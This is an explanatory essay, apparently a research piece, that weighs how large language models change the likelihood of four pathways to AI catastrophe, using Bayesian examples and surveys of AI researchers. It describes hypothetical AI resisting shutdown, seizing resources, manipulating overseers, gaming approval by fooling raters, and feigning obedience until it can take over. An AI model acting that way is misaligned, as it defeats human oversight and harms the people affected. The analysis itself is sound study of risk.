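# What the Rise of Large Language Models Implies for the Different Pathways to AI Catastrophe

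## Pathways to AI catastrophe before and after language models

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which artificial intelligence leads to human extinction or to humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future. If trading software wrecked the world's banks, the damage would be enormous, but it would not count as an AI catastrophe because people could rebuild. This definition is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, summarized Bostrom's term as a catastrophe that permanently extinguishes the intelligent life that began on Earth or destroys part of its potential.

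A pathway is a type of causal story that ends in catastrophe. The distinction between pathways matters because a precaution that works against one can be useless against another. For example, protecting a model from theft may keep it away from terrorists, but it doesn't stop a society from gradually handing its economy to machines. Until the mid-2010s, writing on the danger centred on a single pathway, in which a program improves itself until nobody can stop it. The AI that followed was the large language model, a neural network that learns from an enormous quantity of human writing and that companies sell as a chatbot or an assistant for office work and programming. How much language models should change estimates of the danger depends on the assumptions behind the earlier pathway.

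### The seed AI story

The worry about AI catastrophe is about as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) excerpts a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, ending in utopia or extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

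Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned this into the argument that later writers quote (reprinted in Burden (2023), *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, which could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to explain how to control it. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" rather than be a small program, and he thought human survival depended on building it early.

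Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added the small team to the scenario. His *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) lists his positions without arguing for them. He held that a well-designed mind needs far less data and computation than a human brain, so a small pool of "programmer-teachers" can raise it, with a large stock of electronic data to follow later. At some point the program becomes capable of sustained self-improvement, and its abilities rise sharply to near the limit of its hardware. He measured the time available in computing steps. Processors running at two gigahertz execute about 10¹⁵ steps in sequence in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century. In most retellings, this rise takes days or weeks. Yudkowsky thought a week was possible, but he wrote that his argument would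 hold just as well if it took two years.

Bostrom gave the process its best-known treatment. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), asked whether people could construct a "seed Artificial Intelligence" and set the initial conditions so as to survive the explosion. The book's model of speed is a fraction, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives as follows:

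rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power (the effort that goes into making it smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). While humans do the work, optimization power grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work itself, optimization power grows with the system's own intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, but linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans) fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Later debate mostly distinguishes only between a sudden takeoff of days to months and a gradual one of years, so much of what people now call gradual would have been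 moderate for Bostrom.

Bostrom's example of a dangerous goal, as Burden retells it, is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible, which converts the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. A cautious designer might instead ask for exactly one million paperclips and then a shutdown. But the machine can never be wholly certain that it has counted correctly, and each recount slightly raises the probability of success, so it converts the Earth into a machine for counting paperclips. The problem of stating what humans want precisely enough for a machine to optimize it safely is now usually called value specification. Yudkowsky's list adds another failure, in which researchers with shallow insight build a program that changes itself haphazardly. Its values drift until it becomes clever enough to guarantee the effects of its own modifications, and whatever values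 it has at that point become permanent.

The scenario ends with humans losing control because the machine is better than they are at everything control depends on. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom compared humanity's bargaining position with that of chimpanzees facing humans. Bostrom's conclusion was more guarded than its reputation suggests. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, which reconstructs the book's argument premise by premise, summarizes its central thesis as the claim that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of one.

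### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a machine could be highly intelligent and still value paperclips over a planet. Its orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on its final goal, meaning what it wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which can serve counting grains of sand as well as curing disease. The thesis still holds if moral truths exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, because a machine could plan superbly and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as that a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

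Orthogonality alone does not make a machine dangerous. The instrumental convergence thesis explains why even one with a harmless-sounding goal, such as counting sand, could be. It holds that certain means, such as survival and resources, help with almost any goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever their final goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) had already made this case, calling these tendencies "basic AI drives". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Its programmers don't have to build in any of these drives, because they follow from the goal. The robot will resist being switched off, since it could then play no more chess, and will protect its goal from being rewritten, since its future play would suffer. It also has reason to acquire more computers and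 energy, which would let it play more chess, and nothing in its goal gives weight to the people who own them.

Omohundro also explained why he expected advanced systems to become utility maximizers, agents that score all outcomes on one fixed scale and always pick the action with the highest expected score. Such an agent chooses the action *a* that maximizes Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*), where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* given that action and U(*o*) is the outcome's score. He relied on a theorem from economics that an agent that behaves in any other way can lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. Omohundro argued that a machine that inspects its own design would find and fix the flaws that cause such losses.

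Bostrom also hedged the convergence thesis. An agent might deliberately change its goals, for example to make a promise credible to others, and software that can copy itself has less reason than an animal to protect any one body. Still, the tendency is hard to design away. Burden describes a result by Nate Soares and colleagues about a machine with a shutdown button. If the designer assigns shutdown too little utility, the machine resists it; if the designer assigns too much, the machine manipulates its overseers into pressing the button. If the machine is exactly indifferent, it gambles, because it can force a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares described the earlier arguments for convergence as "primarily philosophical" and set out to give them a mathematical model.

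Both theses concern which minds are possible, not which ones developers will produce, as Bostrom acknowledged about orthogonality. To argue that some minds were more likely than others, he also claimed that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Language models are directly relevant to this engineering claim.

### How developers make a language model

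The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers collect a huge body of text and cut it into short pieces, roughly words. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. A training program compares this forecast with the piece that came next and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to make that piece a little more probable. The usual measure of error is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the true next piece. The error is 0.69 when that probability was 50 per cent and 4.6 when it was 1 per cent, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The network learns facts and grammar without being explicitly taught them, along with a good deal about how people argue and what they object to, because all of this helps to predict text.

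Such a network continues text, which is different from doing what a user asks, so developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. Burden notes that this fine-tuning takes much less time than pretraining, and that one pretrained model can be the base for many specialized versions. Often a prompt describing the task in ordinary language is enough, without further training.

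In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and receives a reward based on how they turn out. The reward may come from people who judge whether an answer helped, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Unlike the other stages, this one rewards results whether or not they resemble anything a human would have written. Part of the older worry also applies here. Burden points out that a sufficiently capable assistant could raise its approval scores by fooling the people who award them, or by taking control of the scoring process.

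### What changed

The older picture of AI differs from language models most plainly in where goals come from. Omohundro's chess robot has a utility function that somebody wrote down or that the robot worked out from its own code. A language model's code doesn't specify a goal, and whatever dispositions the model has come from human text and the training that follows. Bostrom had listed three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want: from the competence of its designers, from a human template whose motives it inherits, or from convergent instrumental reasons. His example of inheritance was a digital copy of a brain, and he warned that even this could lose its values along the way. A language model is a much looser case, since it learns from what people wrote rather than from their brains. The older writers also came closer to current practice than their critics sometimes allow.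 Yudkowsky's chapter gave a fair description of how neural networks get built when it presented, as one route to disaster, researchers piling up algorithms that work without any deep understanding of the whole and then trusting the product to be friendly.

The forecast was most clearly wrong about training cost. In his list, Yudkowsky attributes intelligence mostly to architecture and deep insight, and especially not to "tape-recording lots of parsed English sentences". Language models came from general-purpose architectures and vast amounts of English text and computation. Their prediction error falls along a power law as developers add parameters, data and computation, so each tenfold increase reduces the error by roughly the same proportion. Burden reproduces an estimate that the computation behind leading AI systems doubled about every two years until 2010, then every 5.7 months until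 around 2015, and every 9.9 months after that. A basement team cannot pay for this much computation, but it can copy or fine-tune a model that somebody else has paid for, if it can get one.

Despite high costs, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in the United States and China now compete to sell models that do much the same things, and a method that works for one company tends to spread to the rest. This competition makes it harder for a single project to pull so far ahead that its system has no rival, which is what happens in the seed AI scenario. It also gives every company a reason to rush its safety work.

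The public uses these systems long before they are able to overpower anyone. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 list, one reader objected that if an AI's rise to power took two years and outsiders noticed after one, the world would have a year to destroy the machine. A reply in the thread said that a project could plausibly stay secret for that long. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, when it still made elementary mistakes. Early release lets outsiders find faults while they do little damage. It also gives people who mean harm access to the technology, and it lets offices, schools and ministries grow dependent on it.

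### Four pathways

With these differences in view, the ways in which AI might end in catastrophe fall into four groups.

- Sudden takeover by a seed AI: a small, initially limited program rewrites itself into a superintelligence within days to months and seizes control before anyone can respond.
- Misaligned takeover by systems developed from language models: successors of today's models seize control in pursuit of goals their developers did not intend.
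- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, for example with a weapon or by seizing power for themselves.
- Gradual disempowerment: AI replaces humans in the economy, culture and the state until humans have no influence left, without any single seizure of power.

The two takeover pathways differ in what the takeover starts from, not in how fast it happens. If a large language model redesigned its successors within weeks and those successors took over, the case would belong to the second pathway. Real events could also fit more than one group, for example if a dictator seized power with the help of AI systems and later lost control of them.

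Only the label of the second pathway is new. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two failures that don't require a sudden takeoff, both of which Burden summarizes. In one, institutions deploy many AI systems with objectives that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes rather than actual crimes. As the systems grow more sophisticated, their objectives gain influence relative to human ones, and people lose most of their control without being able to say when it happened. This is an early form of gradual disempowerment. In the other, systems that have learned to seek influence behave obediently while humans can still switch them off, then take over during a war or some other emergency, before any intelligence explosion. That account doesn't depend on language models, but it fits them well enough. Misuse was a familiar concern too, and a 2020 survey of researchers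 covered the relative probabilities of several such scenarios. All of this was in print or under discussion before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success cannot have suggested the scenarios. How much the arrival of language models should change the probability of each is still an open question.

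## How one observation can raise some pathways and lower others

The arrival of language models can be evidence for one pathway to catastrophe and against another, depending on how strongly each pathway would have led a well-informed person to expect them. Probability theory supplies the rule for this comparison, and philosophers of science have found several ways people misapply it.

The rule applies to degrees of belief, numbers between 0 and 1 that express how confident someone is in a claim. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, explains the standard way to measure them with bets. If a person will stake at most *u* on a claim to make a profit of *v*, their degree of belief is *u*/(*u* + *v*). Someone who will risk at most $1 to gain $9 therefore has a degree of belief of 0.1, or 10 per cent. Glymour, who doubts the whole approach, objects among other things that the person may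 not expect to be paid even if they win. Nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct, so bets cannot reveal what people believe about extinction. The figures that researchers give are reports of their own confidence.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose H is a hypothesis and E is an observation. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before the observation, and the posterior, P(H | E), is its probability afterwards. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule connects them:

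P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The term P(E) is the overall probability of the observation. It is the average of the likelihoods under all the competing hypotheses, in which each counts in proportion to its prior:

P(E) = P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + P(H₂) × P(E | H₂) + …

The philosophers Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, write the rule in a form that makes its meaning easier to see:

P(H | E) / P(H) = P(E | H) / P(E)

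The left side is the factor by which the hypothesis's probability changes. The right side compares the hypothesis's likelihood with the average probability of the observation. An observation therefore raises a hypothesis exactly when the likelihood exceeds that average, even if the observation is improbable under the hypothesis. For example, a likelihood of 0.1 is enough if the average is 0.05.

By the same test, an observation can fit a hypothesis perfectly and still make it less probable. Hájek and Joyce give an example from the statistician I. J. Good. A population of 1,000 birds contains either 950 ravens, of which 949 are black, or only 10 ravens, all of them black. Somebody picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven. This fits the hypothesis that all the ravens are black, but black ravens are about 95 times as common in the population that includes a raven of another colour. If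 the two possibilities were equally probable at the start, the probability that all the ravens are black falls from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. Similarly, language models support a story about catastrophe only if they fit it better than they fit the alternatives.

### Two senses of "confirm"

When people say that evidence confirms a theory, they may mean that the theory is now probable, or only that it is more probable than before. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap separated these meanings in the 1962 edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Fitelson's *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support* quotes him as distinguishing "firmness", which is how probable the hypothesis is on the evidence, from "increase in firmness", which is how much new evidence adds to that probability. These are now commonly called absolute and incremental confirmation.

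Carnap had confused the two senses of confirmation in his first edition, and his critic Karl Popper exploited the confusion with an example that Salmon reproduces in *Confirmation and Relevance*. Someone throws a fair die and reports only that the number is even. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the probability of some other number falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The report incrementally confirms the six, but the six is still only half as probable as the alternative. Distinguishing the two senses removes the contradiction Popper thought he had found in Carnap's theory. Salmon adds that a hypothesis could become more probable with each favourable result while its probability only approached 1/4.

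One observation can also incrementally confirm several rival hypotheses at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) describes a patient with an unknown infection who doesn't respond to antibiotics. This makes a bacterial cause less probable and every viral diagnosis under consideration more probable, although at most one of them can be right. In the same way, the rise of large language models could be evidence for three of the four pathways to AI catastrophe and still leave each of them improbable.

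### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented to show how the arithmetic works, though surveys have asked researchers for real estimates. Suppose history could have taken 10,000 equally probable courses from 2010 onwards. In 1,000 of them, a seed AI takes over; in 500, systems developed from language models take over; in 300, people cause a catastrophe by misusing AI; and in 200, humans gradually lose all influence. The other 8,000 contain no AI catastrophe. For now, each course belongs to only one group.

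The observation is that general capability came first through costly, widely used language models. A likelihood of 0.4 for misuse means that 40 per cent of the histories that end in misuse pass through such models. It doesn't imply that the later catastrophe caused the earlier event.

| Outcome | Histories | Likelihood | Histories in which language models came first | Probability before | Probability after |
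|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed AI takeover | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10% | 3.3% |
| Takeover by language-model systems | 500 | 0.6 | 300 | 5% | 9.9% |
| Misuse | 300 | 0.4 | 120 | 3% | 4.0% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 2% | 3.3% |
| No catastrophe | 8,000 | 0.3 | 2,400 | 80% | 79.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 0.302 (average) | 3,020 | 100% | 100% |

The likelihoods are invented, but there are reasons for them. Seed AI takeover gets only 0.1 because in the usual story a small project succeeds before expensive, public AI exists. Takeover by language-model systems gets 0.6 rather than 1 because such systems could also take over in a history where another kind of AI became generally capable first. Gradual disempowerment requires AI throughout the economy, and misuse requires AI within reach of people who want to do harm. Widely used language models meet both requirements, but other kinds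 of AI could too.

Learning that language models came first leaves 3,020 of the 10,000 histories possible. A seed AI takes over in 100 of these, or 3.3 per cent. The average likelihood is 0.302, so outcomes with a higher likelihood gain probability and those with a lower one lose it. The probability of takeover by language-model systems nearly doubles, from 5 to 9.9 per cent. That is strong incremental confirmation but not absolute confirmation, since the odds are still about nine to one against. The reverse is true of "no catastrophe", which loses half a percentage point but remains by far the most probable outcome.

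The total probability of catastrophe rises only from 20 to 20.5 per cent, because language models came first about as often in the catastrophic histories (620 of 2,000, or 31 per cent) as in the safe ones (30 per cent). But the share of seed AI takeover, meaning the probability that a catastrophe comes by that pathway if one comes at all, falls from 50 per cent (1,000 of 2,000) to 16 per cent (100 of 620).

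If general capability had first come in some other way, the other 6,980 histories in the example would have remained. A seed AI takeover occurs in 900 of them, so its probability would have risen from 10 to 12.9 per cent. In general, if an observation raises the probability of a hypothesis, its absence lowers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a psychiatrist who breaks this rule by taking a child's report of abuse as a sign of the father's guilt, when a denial would have been taken as a sign of guilt too. Anyone who would have treated a small self-improving program as evidence for the seed AI story must accept that the arrival of language models instead is evidence against it.

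### Share against absolute probability

The likelihood for "no catastrophe" was 0.3, but an optimist might argue for a higher figure. Costly systems that improve in public give people time to find faults and pass laws, so histories that go well may be especially likely to contain them. Suppose this likelihood is 0.5 and everything else stays the same. Language models now come first in 4,000 of the safe histories instead of 2,400, and they still come first in 620 of the catastrophic ones.

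| Outcome | Before | After, if 0.3 | After, if 0.5 | Share before | Share after, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed AI takeover | 10% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 50% | 16% |
| Takeover by language-model systems | 5% | 9.9% | 6.5% | 25% | 48% |
| Misuse | 3% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 15% | 19% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 2% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 10% | 16% |
| Any catastrophe | 20% | 20.5% | 13.4% | 100% | 100% |

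The total now falls to 13.4 per cent. Misuse falls from 3 to 2.6 per cent because the average likelihood has risen to 0.462 while the likelihood for misuse is still 0.4. Yet misuse's share of the catastrophes rises from 15 to 19 per cent, as before. It would therefore be correct to say both that language models have made misuse less probable and that they have made it a larger part of the danger.

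The shares stay the same because a comparison between two pathways requires only their own priors and likelihoods. Hájek and Joyce express this with odds, the ratio of one hypothesis's probability to another's:

P(H | E) / P(H\* | E) = [P(H) / P(H\*)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | H\*)]

Before we observe the rise of language models, takeover by language-model systems is half as probable as seed AI takeover. That observation is six times as likely under the first pathway as under the second, so afterwards the first is three times as probable. This calculation doesn't involve the histories without a catastrophe, so people who disagree completely about how dangerous AI is can agree on how language models changed the relative probability of the pathways.

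Whether the observation raises the absolute probability of a pathway depends on how likely the observation would be if there were no catastrophe. With the other numbers fixed, the observation raises the probability of misuse only if this likelihood is below about 0.42, and raises the total probability of catastrophe only if it is below 0.31. At 0.2, the total would rise to 27.9 per cent. This likelihood is the hardest to estimate, because "no catastrophe" covers everything from worlds in which engineers solve every safety problem to worlds in which AI progress stops. It cannot be estimated from a detailed account of how one pathway works.

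Even which outcome gained the most depends on the measure used. With the likelihood at 0.5, "no catastrophe" gains 6.6 percentage points and takeover by language-model systems gains only 1.5. Relative to their starting probabilities, however, the takeover pathway gains 30 per cent and "no catastrophe" gains 8 per cent. Fitelson defends a third measure, which divides the likelihood under a hypothesis by the likelihood if the hypothesis is false. It is highest when the evidence proves the hypothesis and lowest when the evidence refutes it. By this measure "no catastrophe" again gains more, at 1.6 against 1.3. The three measures always agree on whether a hypothesis went up or down, but anyone who claims that language models support one outcome more than another needs to say which measure they are using.

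### Pathways that overlap

The example put every history in exactly one row, but a history in which a dictator seized power with AI and then lost control of the AI would belong in two. Adding up separate estimates for each pathway counts such histories twice. If takeover has a probability of 5 per cent, misuse 3 per cent, and both together 1 per cent, the probability that at least one happens is 7 per cent, not 8.

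When two hypotheses overlap, evidence can also make each more likely while making it less likely that at least one is true. Salmon borrows an example from Carnap, a chess tournament with ten players who all have the same chance of winning. Two are local junior women and three are senior women from out of town. The five men are one local junior, two local seniors and two juniors from out of town. At the start, the winner has a 50 per cent chance of being from out of town, a 50 per cent chance of being a senior, and a 70 per cent chance of being at least one of these. We then learn that a woman has won. The probability that the winner is from out of town rises to 60 per cent, and so does the probability that she is a senior. But the probability that she is at least one of these falls to 60 per cent, because the three women from out of town are also the three senior women. Salmon compares this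 to a doctor whose evidence makes viral pneumonia and bacterial pneumonia each more likely, but pneumonia itself less likely.

The same could happen with misuse and takeover. Suppose that language models raise the probability of takeover from 5 to 6 per cent and of misuse from 3 to 4 per cent, but mostly by making one more likely to lead to the other, so that the probability of both rises from 1 to 3.5 per cent. The probability of at least one then falls from 7 to 6.5 per cent. These numbers are invented too, and such a large shift in the overlap may be improbable. But the example shows that sound arguments for a higher risk from each pathway don't establish that the total risk is higher.

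One remedy is to count each history once, under the event that made the catastrophe irreversible. If the dictator's rule was already permanent when the machines took over, the case is misuse. This is harder to apply when one pathway makes another more likely. A society that has handed most of its decisions to AI may be unable to resist a takeover that a less dependent one would have stopped. Whether such a case counts as gradual disempowerment or takeover depends on a convention, and so does each pathway's share of the total risk. The convention matters less in practice, because keeping people in charge of those decisions would help in either case.

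### Facts between the evidence and the catastrophe

Language models bear on catastrophe through more specific facts. The most important are the kind of system that AI turns out to be, the date at which it becomes dangerous, the speed of its progress and the number of developers who have it. If *x* stands for the possible states of one such fact, the probability of a pathway is an average over them:

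P(H | E) = Σ P(*x* | E) × P(H | *x*, E)

The same observation can affect the pathways differently. Competition among several developers counts against the seed AI story, but it also gives a person with bad intentions more places to obtain a model. Slow progress gives governments time to prepare for a takeover, but it may do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a sudden event.

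Effects that work through different facts can also cancel out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of a takeover is 10 per cent if dangerous AI comes early and 4 per cent if it comes late, and that language models raise the probability of an early arrival from 30 to 60 per cent. The probability of takeover would then rise from 5.8 to 7.6 per cent. But suppose we also learn from language models that AI trained on human text is easier to direct, which cuts the risk by a quarter whatever the date. The probability of takeover is then 5.7 per cent, almost unchanged. Considering only one of these effects would suggest a serious change in risk, upward for the timing or downward for the kind of system.

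Separating the facts creates a risk of counting the evidence twice. A forecaster may raise their estimate of the danger because language models arrived, and then raise it again because AI is now expected sooner, even though the models were the reason for expecting it sooner. Whether new evidence raises or lowers a probability can also depend on what someone already knows. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells describes a theory with a probability of 50 per cent that would rise to 70 on learning one fact, to 90 on learning another and to 80 on learning both. The first fact makes the theory more probable for anyone who hasn't learned the second, and less probable for anyone who has. So it isn't safe to estimate the effects of "costly" and "widely used" separately and then combine them as if they were independent.

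It can also be hard to tell which part of a story the evidence counts against. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists almost never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Hájek and Joyce note that the failure may lower the probability of the hypothesis and leave that of an assumption unchanged, raise one and lower the other, or lower both, depending on how probable each combination was beforehand. Salmon shows that a result can even refute the combination while raising the probability of both the hypothesis and the assumption, if neither was very probable beforehand.

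The seed AI pathway is such a combination. It combines the claim that the first dangerous AI will be small and cheap with the claim that it will improve itself suddenly. The high cost of language models is strong evidence against the first claim but much weaker evidence against the second, because an expensive system might also improve itself suddenly. The worked example counts that case as takeover by language-model systems. The drop in the probability of seed AI takeover from 10 to 3.3 per cent therefore applies to the two claims together, and the probability of sudden takeoff in general may have fallen much less.

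### Likelihoods judged after the event

The likelihoods in the worked example should be those a well-informed person would have given in 2010, without knowing what was coming. In practice, people choose them afterwards, when what happened tends to look inevitable, and Bayes' rule doesn't correct for this. Read literally, the rule has the opposite problem. Once someone is certain of an observation, P(E) is 1, so P(E | H) is also 1 for every hypothesis, the ratio between these likelihoods is 1, and the observation cannot change the probability of any hypothesis. Glymour raised this in 1980, and philosophers now call it the problem of old evidence.

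This conflicts with how scientists reason. Eells lists Glymour's examples of theories supported by evidence that was already known. Kepler's laws supported Newton's theory of gravitation, and an irregularity in Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's general relativity. According to *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022), Einstein knew about the irregularity by 1907, years before he had a theory that explained it. It would be absurd to conclude that the irregularity therefore didn't support his theory.

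Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Daniel Garber suggested that the new evidence is the discovery that the theory implies the old fact. A perfect reasoner would have seen the implication at once, but real scientists don't, so it can still surprise them. Others object that this answers a different question, because Mercury's orbit, not a discovery about logic, supported Einstein's theory. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no solution of this type can work and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning already contains an answer.

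Another approach is to ask what somebody would have believed without knowing the evidence. Eells points out that this question may have no definite answer, since some theories would never have occurred to anyone without the evidence. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) defends a simpler reply, that Glymour misread what a likelihood is. A likelihood is the probability that the evidence would have if a hypothesis were true, whether or not anybody has seen the evidence, and it is used to compare hypotheses. The worked example treats likelihoods this way, and this reply seems the most useful for comparing pathways. But it relies on people to estimate these probabilities honestly. The same paper warns that somebody who has adjusted a theory to fit known evidence may overestimate how probable the theory made that evidence.

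How serious this is depends on when each pathway was first described. Eells distinguishes theories that came before the evidence from those that came after it, and among the later ones he singles out those designed to explain the evidence. He holds that a theory designed to explain a fact gets no support from that fact, although its simplicity or other evidence may still support it. The seed AI story came long before language models, so their arrival was a fair test of it. Nobody in 2010 would have singled out "takeover by systems developed from language models" as a pathway, and both its prior of 5 per cent and its likelihood of 0.6 come from people who already knew about the rise of language models. Any increase in probability would be better justified for Christiano's broader 2019 account of influence-seeking systems.

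Old forecasts are a partial check on hindsight, because nobody can revise them after the fact. Yudkowsky had dismissed the route that language models took, so a low likelihood is fair for his version of the seed AI story. Good's forecast of vast neural circuits came closer to what happened, so a higher likelihood is fair for his. If the likelihood for seed AI takeover is 0.3 instead of 0.1, its probability falls only from 10 to 9.3 per cent, and the total rises to 25.5 per cent.

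A defender of the seed AI story could go further and deny that it implies anything about the systems that come before the decisive one. Its likelihood would then equal the average for the other outcomes, about 0.32 in the example, and its probability would stay at 10 per cent. Its share of the four pathways' combined probability would still fall from 50 to 38 per cent, because the other three would all become more probable. This defence also has a drawback, related to the charge that the classic theory is unfalsifiable. If the story implies nothing about early systems, its defenders can discount a language model that behaves well, but they can't cite one that lies or resists shutdown as evidence for the story.

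## Shorter timelines and the total risk

One link between language models and catastrophe is the date at which AI becomes dangerous. This is unusually easy to study because researchers recorded their forecasts both before and after ChatGPT. In the largest series of surveys, the expected date of human-level AI is now 18 years earlier than it was in 2022, while estimates of the danger have changed much less.

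### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third round, from autumn 2023. The group contacted people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in the previous year, and 2,778 of them, about 15 per cent, replied. The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to judge feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

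Half of the respondents received three fixed years and gave a probability for each, while the other half received probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent and gave a year for each. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Newspapers usually quote the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The group collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date is now 2042.

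| | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment, median | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The timing suggests that language models caused most of the change. The date barely moved in the six years before ChatGPT, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had also widened its pool of respondents from two venues to six, but found that this made little difference to the answers. The forecasts for narrower tasks fit this explanation less well. The dates for the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of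 them moved later. Respondents already expected most of these tasks within about a decade, so the dates had less room to move. Even so, the biggest change was in respondents' general impression of how far AI can go, which is hard to check.

The dates also depend heavily on wording. In 2023, respondents given fixed years put the 50 per cent point 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every job more than half a century after they could do every task, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The change between rounds is more informative than any single date because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same.

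Respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected high-level machine intelligence sooner in 2023 than in 2022, but their estimates of the danger did not rise. Both surveys asked respondents to suppose that it will exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent in both years, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent. Perhaps respondents thought the date made little difference, or perhaps they thought an earlier date was more dangerous but found something else about language models reassuring. The results don't show which explanation is right, and most of the people who answered in 2023 had not answered in 2022.

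The table shows answers to a separate question, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer rose from 5 to 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can double as soon as half of them say 10 per cent or more. Portfolio reports that 51 per cent did so in December 2024, counting all three versions of the question together. The disagreement among researchers is much larger than the change. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for the same survey as 1, 10 and 25 per cent.

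A worried minority probably didn't produce the result, although people often suspect that those who worry are more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the group paid people to take part, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of advanced AI had the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. The estimates could still be inaccurate. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other rare events. The latest sample also probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to choose whom to invite.

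### Forecasts from trends in capability

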